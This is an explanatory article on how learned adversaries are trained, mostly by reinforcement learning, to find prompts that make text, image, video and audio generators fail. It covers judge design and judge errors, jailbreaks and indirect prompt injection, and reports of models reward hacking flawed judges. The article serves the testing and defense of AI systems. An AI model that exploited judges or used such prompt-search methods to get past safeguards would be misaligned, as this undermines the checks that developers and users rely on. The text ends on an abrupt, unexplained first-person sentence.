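# How learned adversaries find prompts that make text, image, video and audio generators fail

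## The search problem: a target model, an output criterion and an adversary

A generative model produces text, images, video or sound in response to a prompt, usually a few words or sentences that a user types. One way to test it is to train a second model to find prompts that make it fail. The second model proposes a prompt, the generative model produces an output, and a scoring step rates how badly that output breaks some requirement. The second model then shifts toward prompts like those that produced the worst outputs. If the search works, the second model's prompts cause failures far more often than ordinary users' prompts do.

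This is a form of red teaming, in which people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term to the US military of the 1960s, which used a "red team" to model Soviet behaviour. They also surveyed 104 papers on testing generative AI and found no agreed definition of red teaming, so the parts of the search problem need to be defined.

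### The parts

The target model is the generative model under test. It draws each output at random from a distribution that depends on the prompt, so the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A prompt therefore has a failure rate rather than a single pass or fail result. For example, if someone asks an image model for a shop front with the word "Bakery" over the door, and the word is misspelled in 3 of 20 images, the prompt's failure rate is roughly 15%.

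The output criterion is the requirement that an output must meet, which in this example is correctly spelled lettering. Other criteria are that a picture shows what the user requested, that speech is intelligible, or that a reply contains no sexual or violent material. A judge decides whether an output breaks the criterion, often by giving the probability that it does. The judge may be a trained classifier, a short program or a person. Judges make mistakes that a search can learn to exploit.

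The adversary is the model or search procedure that proposes the prompts. Its reward is the number it learns to raise, usually the judge's score or a value computed from that score. An adversarial prompt is one that the adversary finds, or a person writes, because it makes the target model's output break the criterion.

### The objective

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write the problem down for language models in a form that carries over to other media once the judge changes. In slightly simplified notation, the adversary solves

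$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y an output and s(x, y) the judge's score, which for Yun and colleagues is a classifier's probability that a response is toxic. The inner average runs over the outputs that the target model might give to one prompt. The outer average runs over the prompts that the adversary might propose. Training changes only θ, the adversary's parameters; the target model's parameters, φ, stay where they are. A fixed target keeps the problem manageable, because a prompt's expected score is the same at the end of the search as at the start. (Some methods train both models and give up that convenience.)

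The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the adversary's prompts move away from a reference distribution, such as the prompts an ordinary language model would write. β sets the penalty's weight. Yun and colleagues include it to keep the prompts natural and comprehensible.

It may seem odd to search for a distribution of prompts when one bad prompt would prove the point. *AutoRed* (2025) in fact gives the plainer version, which looks for the single prompt with the highest expected score. Without the penalty the two versions have the same answer: an average can never exceed its largest member, so the adversary does best by proposing the worst prompt over and over. That is little use to a developer who wants to repair more than one fault. With the penalty, the best possible adversary spreads out:

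$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(\bar{s}(x)/\beta\big)$$

where s̄(x) is the prompt's expected score. Each prompt starts from its reference probability and gets a boost that grows exponentially with how badly the target model does on it. Yun and colleagues read the task this way, as sampling broadly from the prompts that fail, and they treat plain reward maximisation as a misstatement of it.

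The formula also works for criteria other than toxicity. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, define an adversarial prompt with an arbitrary loss function, for text and image models alike. One of their losses uses an image classifier to reward pictures of a chosen object. Another rewards gibberish, using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Their definition also specifies which prompts the adversary may use. In one task they searched for a few tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to place before "a picture of a mountain" so that the image model Stable Diffusion would draw dogs. They excluded words such as "puppy" and "labrador", because the search could otherwise have ended quickly with a prompt that simply asked for a dog, which nobody would call a failure.

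In a more recent variant, the adversary receives the criterion as part of its input, so one adversary can, at least in principle, serve many criteria. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trains an adversary to write prompts from a description of the goal and tests it on goals that it had not met in training.

### Three kinds of prompt

To see what such a search measures, suppose a product's users send three kinds of prompt, and the target model fails on them at very different rates.

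| Kind of prompt | Share of users' prompts | Failure rate | Failures per 1,000 users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Less common | 9% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Rare | 1% | 40% | 4.0 |
| All | 100% | 0.67% | 6.7 |

A tester who draws 1,000 prompts at random from the deployment distribution, the mix that real users will send, finds about 6.7 failures. An adversary that has discovered the rare kind and proposes 1,000 prompts of only that kind finds about 400. The tester's count estimates how often users will meet a failure, while the adversary's gives the failure rate for the rare kind alone, regardless of how often users send such prompts. If the rare kind made up one prompt in 100,000 instead of one in 100, random testing would find about 2.7 failures per 1,000 and the adversary would still find 400.

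Engineers who validate aircraft and self-driving cars in simulation already have terms for these tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three: falsification, which looks for any input that makes the system fail; most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the failure most likely to occur in use; and failure probability estimation. Random testing from the deployment distribution estimates the failure probability. An adversary without a KL penalty does falsification. Adding the penalty moves it some way toward finding likely failures, if the reference distribution resembles what users send.

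Corso and colleagues also explain that guided search is useful because random search can be inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare. In the example, a random tester needs 250 prompts on average to find one failure of the rare kind. At a share of one in 100,000, the tester would need 250,000.

Guided search has the opposite weakness. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, which leaves the rest of the space unexplored. An adversary that has converged on the rare kind never reports the less common kind, which accounts for more than a quarter of the failures users see. If the developer repaired the rare kind completely, users would still meet 2.7 failures per 1,000 prompts, and a fresh search would reach at most 20 per 1,000.

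The reported failure rate also depends on settings that the tester chooses, even when the target model stays the same. If the reference is the deployment distribution and the judge never errs, the formula for the best possible adversary gives about 9 failures per 1,000 prompts when β is 1, hardly more than random testing finds. It gives about 142 when β is 0.1 and about 387 when β is 0.05.

The rule for counting successes matters just as much. Results are usually summarized by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the judge finds a failure. In *GPT-Red*, a report on an adversary that OpenAI trained to attack its own language models, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) count an attempt as a success if at least one of its attacks works. If a single try with the rare kind of prompt succeeds 40% of the time, at least one of five independent tries would succeed 92%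 of the time, so neither percentage means much unless the counting rule and the number of tries are reported with it.

### What the adversary can see

Black-box access means the adversary sees only the target model's outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the gradients, the derivatives that measure how a small change in the input would change the result. In the US standards agency NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, a white-box attacker also knows the training data. NIST also recognises a range of "gray-box" cases between black-box and white-box access.

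Researchers use labels such as "black-box" loosely. Wallace and colleagues describe their adversary's access as black-box, but the adversary often receives the probabilities that the target model assigned to each token, and sometimes the full record of what the target did after reading the attack, which is much more than an outsider can get through a chat window.

A white-box search can use gradients to decide how to change a prompt, while a black-box search has to try each prompt and score the outputs, which is slow. Maus and colleagues report that scoring one prompt on only five outputs could take several minutes, and they stopped each search after 5,000 prompts, or 10,000 for the hardest task. There are still strong practical reasons to use black-box methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience,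 observes that gradient methods take a lot of computation and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not provide, and that simple prompting often works as well or better. However, a developer testing its own model does have the weights, and NIST gives the main reason to use them, which is that white-box attacks test a system against the worst case.

Papers differ widely in what they let the adversary do. Feffer and colleagues found some that let it only send prompts and others that let it poison the target's training data. A failure that only a white-box search can find still counts, but it is weaker evidence of what an outsider is likely to discover.

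### Hostile and innocent prompts

"Adversarial" describes how someone found a prompt, not the person who later types it. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, separates explicitly adversarial queries from implicitly adversarial ones. An explicit query contains language that violates the product's policy, or tries to trick the model into an unsafe answer. An implicit query looks innocuous but touches a contentious or sensitive subject, such as health, finance or religion, where the model may fail even if the user isn't trying to make it fail. Google advises testers to include implicit queries, partly because safety features are likely to catch highly toxic wording.

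Microsoft's red team emulates both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. Innocent prompts will matter most for criteria such as legibility, since few people try to make a model misspell a sign.

### Neighbouring ideas

An adversary in red teaming is most likely to be confused with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) train two networks at once. A generator turns random noise into fake data, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. In theory, training ends when the fakes match the data's distribution and the discriminator can do no better than give every sample a probability of one half. The purpose is to build a good generator, whereas an adversary in red teaming writes prompts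 for a target model that somebody else has already built, and the target model generates the images. Goodfellow and colleagues add to the confusion by calling the discriminator an "adversary". Both methods can suffer from mode collapse, in which a GAN's generator turns many different inputs into the same output, or a prompt-writing adversary narrows to a few prompts that succeed.

Adversarial examples come from work on classifiers. An attacker alters an input so slightly that it still resembles the original, but the classifier changes its answer. Maus and colleagues point out that a generator's output is open-ended rather than a label, and that a prompt is written from scratch, so there is no original to alter. They therefore had to restrict the allowed prompts directly instead of limiting their distance from a starting text.

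A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to withhold. Other adversarial prompts cause failures such as garbled lettering, which don't involve bypassing a restriction. According to Yun and colleagues, jailbreak research mostly concerns how well an attack works and whether it transfers to other models, whereas they want a varied collection of prompts for retraining the target.

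Wallace and colleagues define prompt injection as causing a model to follow untrusted instructions that conflict with what the developer or user intended. The user can type the attack directly, or the attack can be indirect, placed in a web page, document or tool result that the model reads while working for somebody else. The resulting output might look harmless on its own, so the judge has to know whose instructions the model should have followed. The search is the same as before, except that in an indirect attack the adversary writes into that page, document or tool result instead of the user's message.

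Software testers have long used fuzzing, in which one program feeds another many mutated inputs and checks whether it crashes. Crashes are easy to detect, but deciding whether a picture is faithful to its prompt requires a judge. According to *AutoRed*, GPTFuzzer uses mutation to generate attacks by rewriting templates that people wrote. A simple fuzzer keeps the inputs that worked and mutates them again. A learned adversary also updates a model, which can then write prompts unlike any it wrote before.

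Lastly, a benchmark is a fixed list of prompts. Every model is tested on the same list, so benchmark scores are easier to compare than an adversary's, because each search ends up at different prompts. However, a fixed list cannot follow up a weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people have already identified, and use red teaming partly to define new ones. A benchmark drawn from real traffic would estimate the 6.7 in the example above but, unless it was large, would contain very few prompts of the kind that produces the 400.

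### From hand-written tests to trained adversaries

People wrote the early tests by hand, and the cost of their labour limited the number and variety of failures they found. By 2019 researchers were also using gradients to search for trigger strings that made language models produce offensive text, but the strings read as nonsense and were poor examples of what a user might type. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead used a language model to write fluent questions and, in one version, trained it using a classifier's scores. In 2023 gradient-guided search again produced nonsense strings, this time suffixes that worked as jailbreaks across many requests and models. The biggest change since then has been in scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against target models that were learning at the same time, using computing power comparable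 to that of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

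## Turning a criterion into a score

An output criterion usually starts as a sentence, such as "the reply must not reveal anyone's identity number" or "the video must not show graphic injury". The judge has to apply that sentence to each output and return a number.

### Kinds of judge

If the criterion concerns a fixed pattern, the judge can be a short program. Perez and colleagues give the example of a Python function that checks whether a reply contains a social security number. It returns 1 or 0, takes almost no compute and always gives the same reply the same score.

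A classifier learns the criterion from labelled examples. To detect offensive replies, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on a dataset of hostile conversations with chatbots. The classifier read the conversation as well as the reply, because classifiers that saw only the reply were inaccurate. For each reply it returned r, the probability that the reply was offensive, and the adversary's reward was −log(1 − r). The reward is 0 when r is 0, about 2.3 when r is 90% and about 4.6 when r is 99%. An adversary therefore gains as much from raising r from 90% to 99% as from raising it from 0 to 90%, so training pushes it toward outputs that the classifier is nearly certain are offensive.

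A general-purpose model can also judge outputs if the developer gives it a written rubric. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for video models, showed a model the frames of each generated video and asked whether they were directly and explicitly harmful, yes or no. Under the rubric, the judge had to go by the frames and not the prompt, since a video model can receive a harmful request and produce something harmless. Rubrics are quick to change. In an early example, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each attack goal had its own written criteria, which supplied the adversary's reward for that goal. Some model judges return a probability instead of a word. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that answers a fixed question, such as whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm,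 with the probability that the answer is yes.

When the criterion is fidelity to the request, the judge can be a similarity score. A common one, CLIPScore, converts the prompt and the image into vectors and measures the angle between them. It needs no examples of failure, but it is coarse. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) did not use CLIPScore or two similar scores to rate videos, because a model given a grid of frames matches people's judgments of actions and spatial arrangement more closely. A reward can also combine scores. In *AUTEUR* (2026), an adversary for sound generators, the reward is a weighted average of harmfulness and fidelity.

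People can apply a criterion directly, but they are too slow to score a whole search. Each training run in Lee and colleagues' study produced 76,800 responses, which would take one person 1,280 hours to score at a minute each. In practice, people label examples for a classifier or check a sample of another judge's verdicts.

### Exact rules and matters of taste

A program that looks for identity numbers can mistakenly flag a part number with the same pattern of digits, or miss an identity number that the model spelled out in words. The developer can find such faults by reading the program, and everyone will agree that they are faults. But people disagree about how to apply criteria such as "harmful", "untrue" or "natural-sounding", so the judge has no fixed answer to match.

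*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had two people label each of 20,000 statements written by GPT-3 as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The two labels matched for 60.5% of the statements, and for 11.7% one person chose "true" and the other "false". The right answer can also depend on who receives the output. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives each user a profile of banned and allowed content, so the same image can pass for one user and fail for another. Its model judge agreed with the majority of three experts in 84.2% of 120 cases, and when it erred, it tended to flag ambiguous images.

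Disagreement among human raters limits how closely any judge can agree with them. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), pairs of human raters had an average correlation of 0.596, where 1 would mean that their scores rose and fell together perfectly. Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.640 with the same raters, so it agreed with them at least as closely as they agreed with each other. The correlation for OpenAI's GPT-4o was only 0.355.

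Model judges usually agree more closely with people when the criterion is narrower. *VPA-Guard* (2026) compared a model judge's scores with those of three experts and found the weakest correlation, 0.546, on how harmful the finished video was, which it calls the most subjective part of the evaluation. By contrast, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, gave people and model judges a specific written rubric for each response. All six judges agreed closely with people over 1,712 observations, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.77 and 0.87.

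Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. Two judges that each flagged 95% of outputs at random would agree 90.5% of the time and have a kappa of 0. *AdversaBench* (2026), which confirms failures with a panel of three judges, warns of exactly this pattern: when most outputs are failures, high raw agreement can hide a kappa near zero.

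### How often judges agree with people

Several studies compared model judges with people on samples of outputs. For text, *Chain of Risk* (2026) used a balanced sample and three annotators, and *IndicSafeEval* (2026) had two native speakers rate each reply in Hindi, Bengali or Marathi. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) had three people label replies without seeing the judge's scores. For images, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested three safety classifiers against labels that two people had agreed on, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) used majority votes from a pool of 20 volunteers. For speech, *DRAMA-Eval* (2026) checked whether the judge matched people's preference between a generated clip and a real recording, with half credit when only the judge or only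 the people called a tie.

| Study | What people judged | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Chain of Risk* | 80 text samples, severity from 1 to 5 | 84.7% for reasoning, 86.7% for final replies |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Text in three languages, safe or unsafe | Kappa 0.81 to 0.84 |
| *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* | 375 text replies to prompts with images | 91.7%, kappa 0.82 |
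| *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* | 400 images, safe or unsafe | 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% for three classifiers |
| *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* | 328 images, four labels | 62.2%, or 82.6% after merging "safe" and "partial" |
| *VMDT* | 435 verdicts on videos | 83.4% and 87.6% for two researchers |
| *DRAMA-Eval* | Speech, six qualities | 65% to 73% with individuals, 66% to 82% with the most common label |

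The VMDT figures may overstate agreement, because the researchers saw each verdict before saying whether they agreed with it. The two image studies show that results depend heavily on the choice of judge and labels. On the same 400 images, one classifier did little better than guessing, while another agreed with people nine times in ten.

A judge that agrees well with people on one dataset may not do so on another. In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026), the judge that ranked last of four on one set of expert ratings ranked first on another. A different judge's correlation with the experts ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 when only the wording of the question changed. *PhysVidBench* (2025), which scores whether videos obey everyday physics, found that its scores' correlation with people's ranged from 0.45 to 0.69 depending on which model had generated the videos.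 A developer who uses such a judge to compare two video models is partly measuring how well the judge can score each model's videos.

Automated judges also have trouble detecting harm that sound and picture convey only together. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) ran three judges on 32,592 clips with sound. People who inspected the results found that the judges had missed such harm, as well as harmful text inside the frames.

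### Rare failures and false alarms

When real failures are rare, a judge can have a high agreement rate even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a target model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 truly fail. The judge catches 90% of the failures, which is 45, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950, which is 199. Only 18% of its 244 flags are real failures. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would put the failure rate at 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate of 0.5%. This judge is still right on 98% of all outputs, which is higher than every agreement rate in the table, although its kappa is only about 0.30.

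In general, if a share π of outputs truly fail, and the judge catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of its flags that are real, which statisticians call precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) reports a worse case in practice. The study gave 20 models harmless requests on sensitive subjects, some of them inside comic strips. People judged 45 of the 1,435 responses harmful, while a majority vote of automated judges flagged 352. The vote wrongly flagged 23.4% of the harmless responses and missed 42.2% of the harmful ones, so only about 26 of the 352 flags, or 7%, were correct. Many of the false alarms came from sensitive vocabulary in harmless replies. The same judges did much better on harmful requests,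 with 10.0% false alarms and 18.3% misses.

The split-image study's results look far more reassuring, partly because 64% of its sample was truly unsafe. Its judge wrongly flagged 8.9% of the safe replies and missed 7.9% of the unsafe ones, so about 95% of its flags were correct. If it had the same error rates on the 10,000 outputs above, about 5% of its flags would be correct.

### When the adversary learns from the judge

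A learned adversary may not solve this problem, even though it makes real failures common. If 40% of the outputs it elicits truly fail, as with the rare prompts in the earlier example, then 97% of the judge's flags are correct, provided the judge still flags 90% of real failures and 2% of sound outputs. Those rates are averages over ordinary outputs, and they may not hold here because the adversary moves toward whatever scores highest, including sound outputs that the judge wrongly flags.

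Suppose that on one in 10,000 prompts in the reference distribution, the target model does nothing wrong but the judge flags 95% of the outputs. These prompts hardly affect the 2% average, but their expected score is 0.95, against about 0.37 for prompts that truly fail 40% of the time. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best possible adversary gives the wrongly flagged prompts a boost more than 300 times as large. The adversary would propose them about three times as often as the truly failing prompts, even though the truly failing prompts start out a hundred times as common.

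This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was supposed to measure. It doesn't require learning. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs at random, 200 attempts on a harmless target will produce at least one false success 98% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined Best-of-N, an attack of this type that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. When the study multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, Best-of-N fell from the best attack to the worst in one comparison. The study also tracked several attacks as they progressed and found that people's harm ratings of the outputs stayed roughly flat. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because people had rated only outputs that one judge had already flagged.

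A researcher who worked on adversarial training at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has described a search for realistic text that an injury classifier would get wrong. The search used a language model's probabilities to test realism. When the language model was small and the threshold was badly set, the search often returned a sentence of seemingly random words that the language model rated as fairly probable and the classifier rated low for injury. So a search can also exploit a learned measure of realism, such as the reference distribution in a KL penalty.

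Experiments that train models against judges for other purposes give some idea of how quickly this happens. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems, with another model's verdict as the only reward. One judge was deliberately flawed so that it accepted any answer outside the required box. Exploitation began at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A model that produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples never learned to exploit the flaw. The study counts as exploitation only the rise in wrong but accepted answers since the start of training, which excludes errors the judge made anyway.

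Judges may become harder to fool as they improve. *RLSR* (2025) reports that models in training quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but that GPT-4o resisted. Lee and colleagues' results also give some reason for optimism. They trained language models to give harmless replies, using Jev's probability as the reward. Unlike an adversary, a model trained this way gains when the judge misses harm. By another classifier's estimate, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. But it rose in both runs where they rounded the probability to a yes or no at 50% and used that as the reward.

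### Checking the judge

One precaution is to use a separate judge for the final count. *AUTEUR* does this with a second audio model, and *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) does it with GPT-4o. *ADVERSA* (2026) goes further and never shows the attacker a judge's score. This removes the incentive to exploit the judge, but also the signal an adversary could learn from.

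A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the base-rate example, suppose a second judge with the same error rates rechecks the 244 flags. If its errors are independent, it keeps about 40 real failures and 4 false alarms, so 91% of the remaining flags are correct. If it repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, 29% are correct.

Real judges share many mistakes. In Lee and colleagues' offline tests, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Two other safety classifiers confidently passed 15 and 16 of those 30, whereas independent errors would have produced about 3. Of 10 training responses that Jev confidently passed but people had labelled harmful, even the strongest language models caught at most one. Jev made no confident false alarms in the offline tests, so an adversary might find less to exploit in it, but the adversary would also get no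 reward for finding harmful responses that Jev confidently passes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* comes close to testing a second judge directly. It ran five attacks against four language models, used one judge to flag outputs as harmful, and had people label the flagged outputs. Four other safety judges then did only slightly better than chance at separating real failures from false alarms in a sample with equal numbers of each, which is the task a second judge has to do. The title overstates how badly judges do in general, since most outputs of an attack are plain refusals that any judge should recognise.

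Adding more judges doesn't solve this. On some requests the four judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. Three of them were right on 51% to 59% of outputs overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the other judges got wrong. A panel can, however, expose disagreement. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart on the same target models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges, so it reports its results under several of them. A tester can send disputed outputs to people, but this won't catch errors that all the judges share.

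People can weed out a judge's false alarms much more easily than they can find the failures it missed. In the base-rate example, a person could read all 244 flagged outputs in an afternoon and find the 45 real failures. The 5 missed failures are among 9,756 unflagged outputs, about one in 2,000. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the judge's threshold to catch more failures, though this also gives people more false alarms to clear.

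The people also have to check outputs like the ones the judge will score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers tuned to 80% agreement with human labels on 15 software repositories, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), one judge both guided a search for harmful videos and scored the results. People confirmed 87% of its positive verdicts on clips in their normal order. When the researchers shuffled the frames, the judge labeled 54% of the clips harmful, while people labeled 11% harmful. Because an adversary's outputs drift away from ordinary ones as it learns, labels collected before the search can't establish that the judge is accurate afterwards, so people need to label a fresh sample of what the search found.

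### Building the criterion from the target's outputs

Casper and colleagues ask what an adversary adds if a good classifier for the failure already exists, since the developer could use it to filter the outputs. They argue that red teaming is most useful when nobody has defined the failure precisely, and that the definition should come from studying the target model.

Their method has three steps: explore, establish and exploit. They first sampled outputs from the target model, grouped them by similarity and drew from every group, so that reviewers would see the range of its behaviour. People then labelled those outputs, and the researchers trained five classifiers on the labels to establish the criterion. Finally, the researchers trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, with the classifiers' scores as the main part of its reward.

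The main experiment looked for obvious falsehoods from GPT-3. After reading the outputs, the researchers changed the criterion to include a "neither" label, because many statements were opinions, or too vague or obscure to call true or false. For comparison, they trained a second set of classifiers on CREAK, an existing dataset with only true and false claims. Against the CREAK classifiers, the adversary raised the share of outputs classed as false from 61% to 95%, but the outputs showed no tendency to be untrue. Many described violent events and made no checkable claim, yet the classifiers had to label them either true or false. Against the classifiers trained on GPT-3's own outputs, the share rose from 30% to 74%, and the adversary's prompts led GPT-3 to produce what looked like political misinformation.

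Human labels also mattered. ChatGPT's labels for the same statements matched the human labels 54% of the time, and an adversary trained against classifiers that had learned from ChatGPT's labels again produced text with no apparent tendency to be false.

The comparison between classifiers is better evidence than the 74%, because the 74% comes from the same classifiers that supplied the reward. Those classifiers detected only 44% of the false statements in a validation set. Their training data also included very little like what the adversary eventually found. Only one of the statements that people had labelled false mentioned Democrats, and none mentioned Republicans. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers generalised to politics. Checking that would require people to label the adversary's finds as well, and those labelled examples could also be used to train the next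 judge.

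## Learning from scores alone: reinforcement learning

An adversary with black-box access can learn only from the target's outputs and their scores. Researchers usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The adversary normally starts as a language model that already writes fluent prompts, and training makes it more likely to write prompts that score well.

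### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary writes a batch of prompts, sampling each one at random.
2. The target model produces an output for each prompt.
3. The judge scores each output, and the score becomes the prompt's reward.
4. The training program adjusts the adversary's parameters slightly, so that prompts with above-average rewards become more probable and prompts with below-average rewards become less probable.

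Suppose a batch contains four prompts whose outputs score 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The average is 0.3, so the scores differ from it by +0.6, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The prompt that scored 0.2 becomes less probable, even though its output was slightly bad, because its score was below the average.

Written as a formula, the fourth step is the policy-gradient update:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(R_i - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)$$

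Here θ is the adversary's parameters, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. N is the number of prompts in the batch, x_i is one of them and R_i is its reward. The baseline, b, is the average reward in the example. p_θ(x_i) is the probability that the adversary would write x_i, and the gradient ∇_θ log p_θ(x_i) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The parameters move in that direction if R_i is above b and in the opposite direction if it is below b.

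The update needs no gradient from the target or the judge. Write R(x) for the average reward of prompt x. The quantity to raise is the sum of p_θ(x)R(x) over all prompts, and its gradient is

$$\sum_x R(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The right-hand side is an average over the adversary's own prompts, so a batch of samples can estimate it. The target and the judge contribute only the number R(x), so the target can be a commercial service and the judge can be a short program. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, since the probabilities always sum to one, but it makes the estimate less noisy.

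The KL penalty can go into the reward, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out:

$$R_i = s(x_i, y_i) - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_i)}$$

A prompt that the adversary writes ten times as often as the reference model would loses about 2.3β from its score.

The simplest version of this method is REINFORCE. Actor-critic methods replace the batch average with a learned baseline, the reward predicted by part of the network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the adversary write several prompts from one instruction and compares each prompt's reward with the group's average.

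These methods learn only from prompts that the adversary happens to write. If every output in a batch scores 0, the scores don't differ, so the adversary can't learn anything from them. The output doesn't have to be text, so the same approach can train an adversary against a sound generator, as *AUTEUR* does.

### The founding experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment by Perez and colleagues. Their target was a chatbot that DeepMind had made by placing a hand-written introduction before each conversation with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The adversary was also Gopher, but with instructions to write questions that might open a conversation. The offensiveness classifier described earlier scored each of the chatbot's replies.

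They compared four ways of producing the questions. In the zero-shot method, they gave the adversary the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, without requesting provocative ones, and let it continue. Of the 500,000 different questions they collected this way, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

In the few-shot method, they added five of the zero-shot questions to the list as examples, chosen at random but with a strong preference for questions that had drawn offensive replies. A question's chance of being chosen was proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r was the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive. A question whose reply scored 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.

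For the supervised method, they fine-tuned the adversary on 90% of the failing zero-shot questions, making only one pass over the data to preserve variety.

For reinforcement learning, they started from the supervised adversary and trained it with an actor-critic method, penalizing it for moving away from that starting point. The training loss weighted the penalty by α, a number between 0 and 1, and the reward by 1 − α. They gave any text without a question mark a reward of −3.

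The supervised start gave the adversary more failures to learn from. Each update used 16 questions. At the zero-shot failure rate, about 55% of such batches would contain no offensive reply at all, while at the supervised adversary's rate of 8.7% only about 23% would. (The classifier returns a probability, so even a batch without failures carries some information.)

For comparison, Perez and colleagues also asked the chatbot questions written by people paid to provoke chatbots. These were the 2,598 conversation-opening questions in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. The table gives the results. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions' wording overlaps, so a lower score means more variety.

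| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
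| Human-written | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning produced questions about as difficult and varied as the human-written ones. With the weakest penalty, its questions drew offensive replies 3.6 times as often as the human-written ones did, but 78% of the generated questions contained the word "invisible", because training had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

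I would be wrong to call that a discovery.

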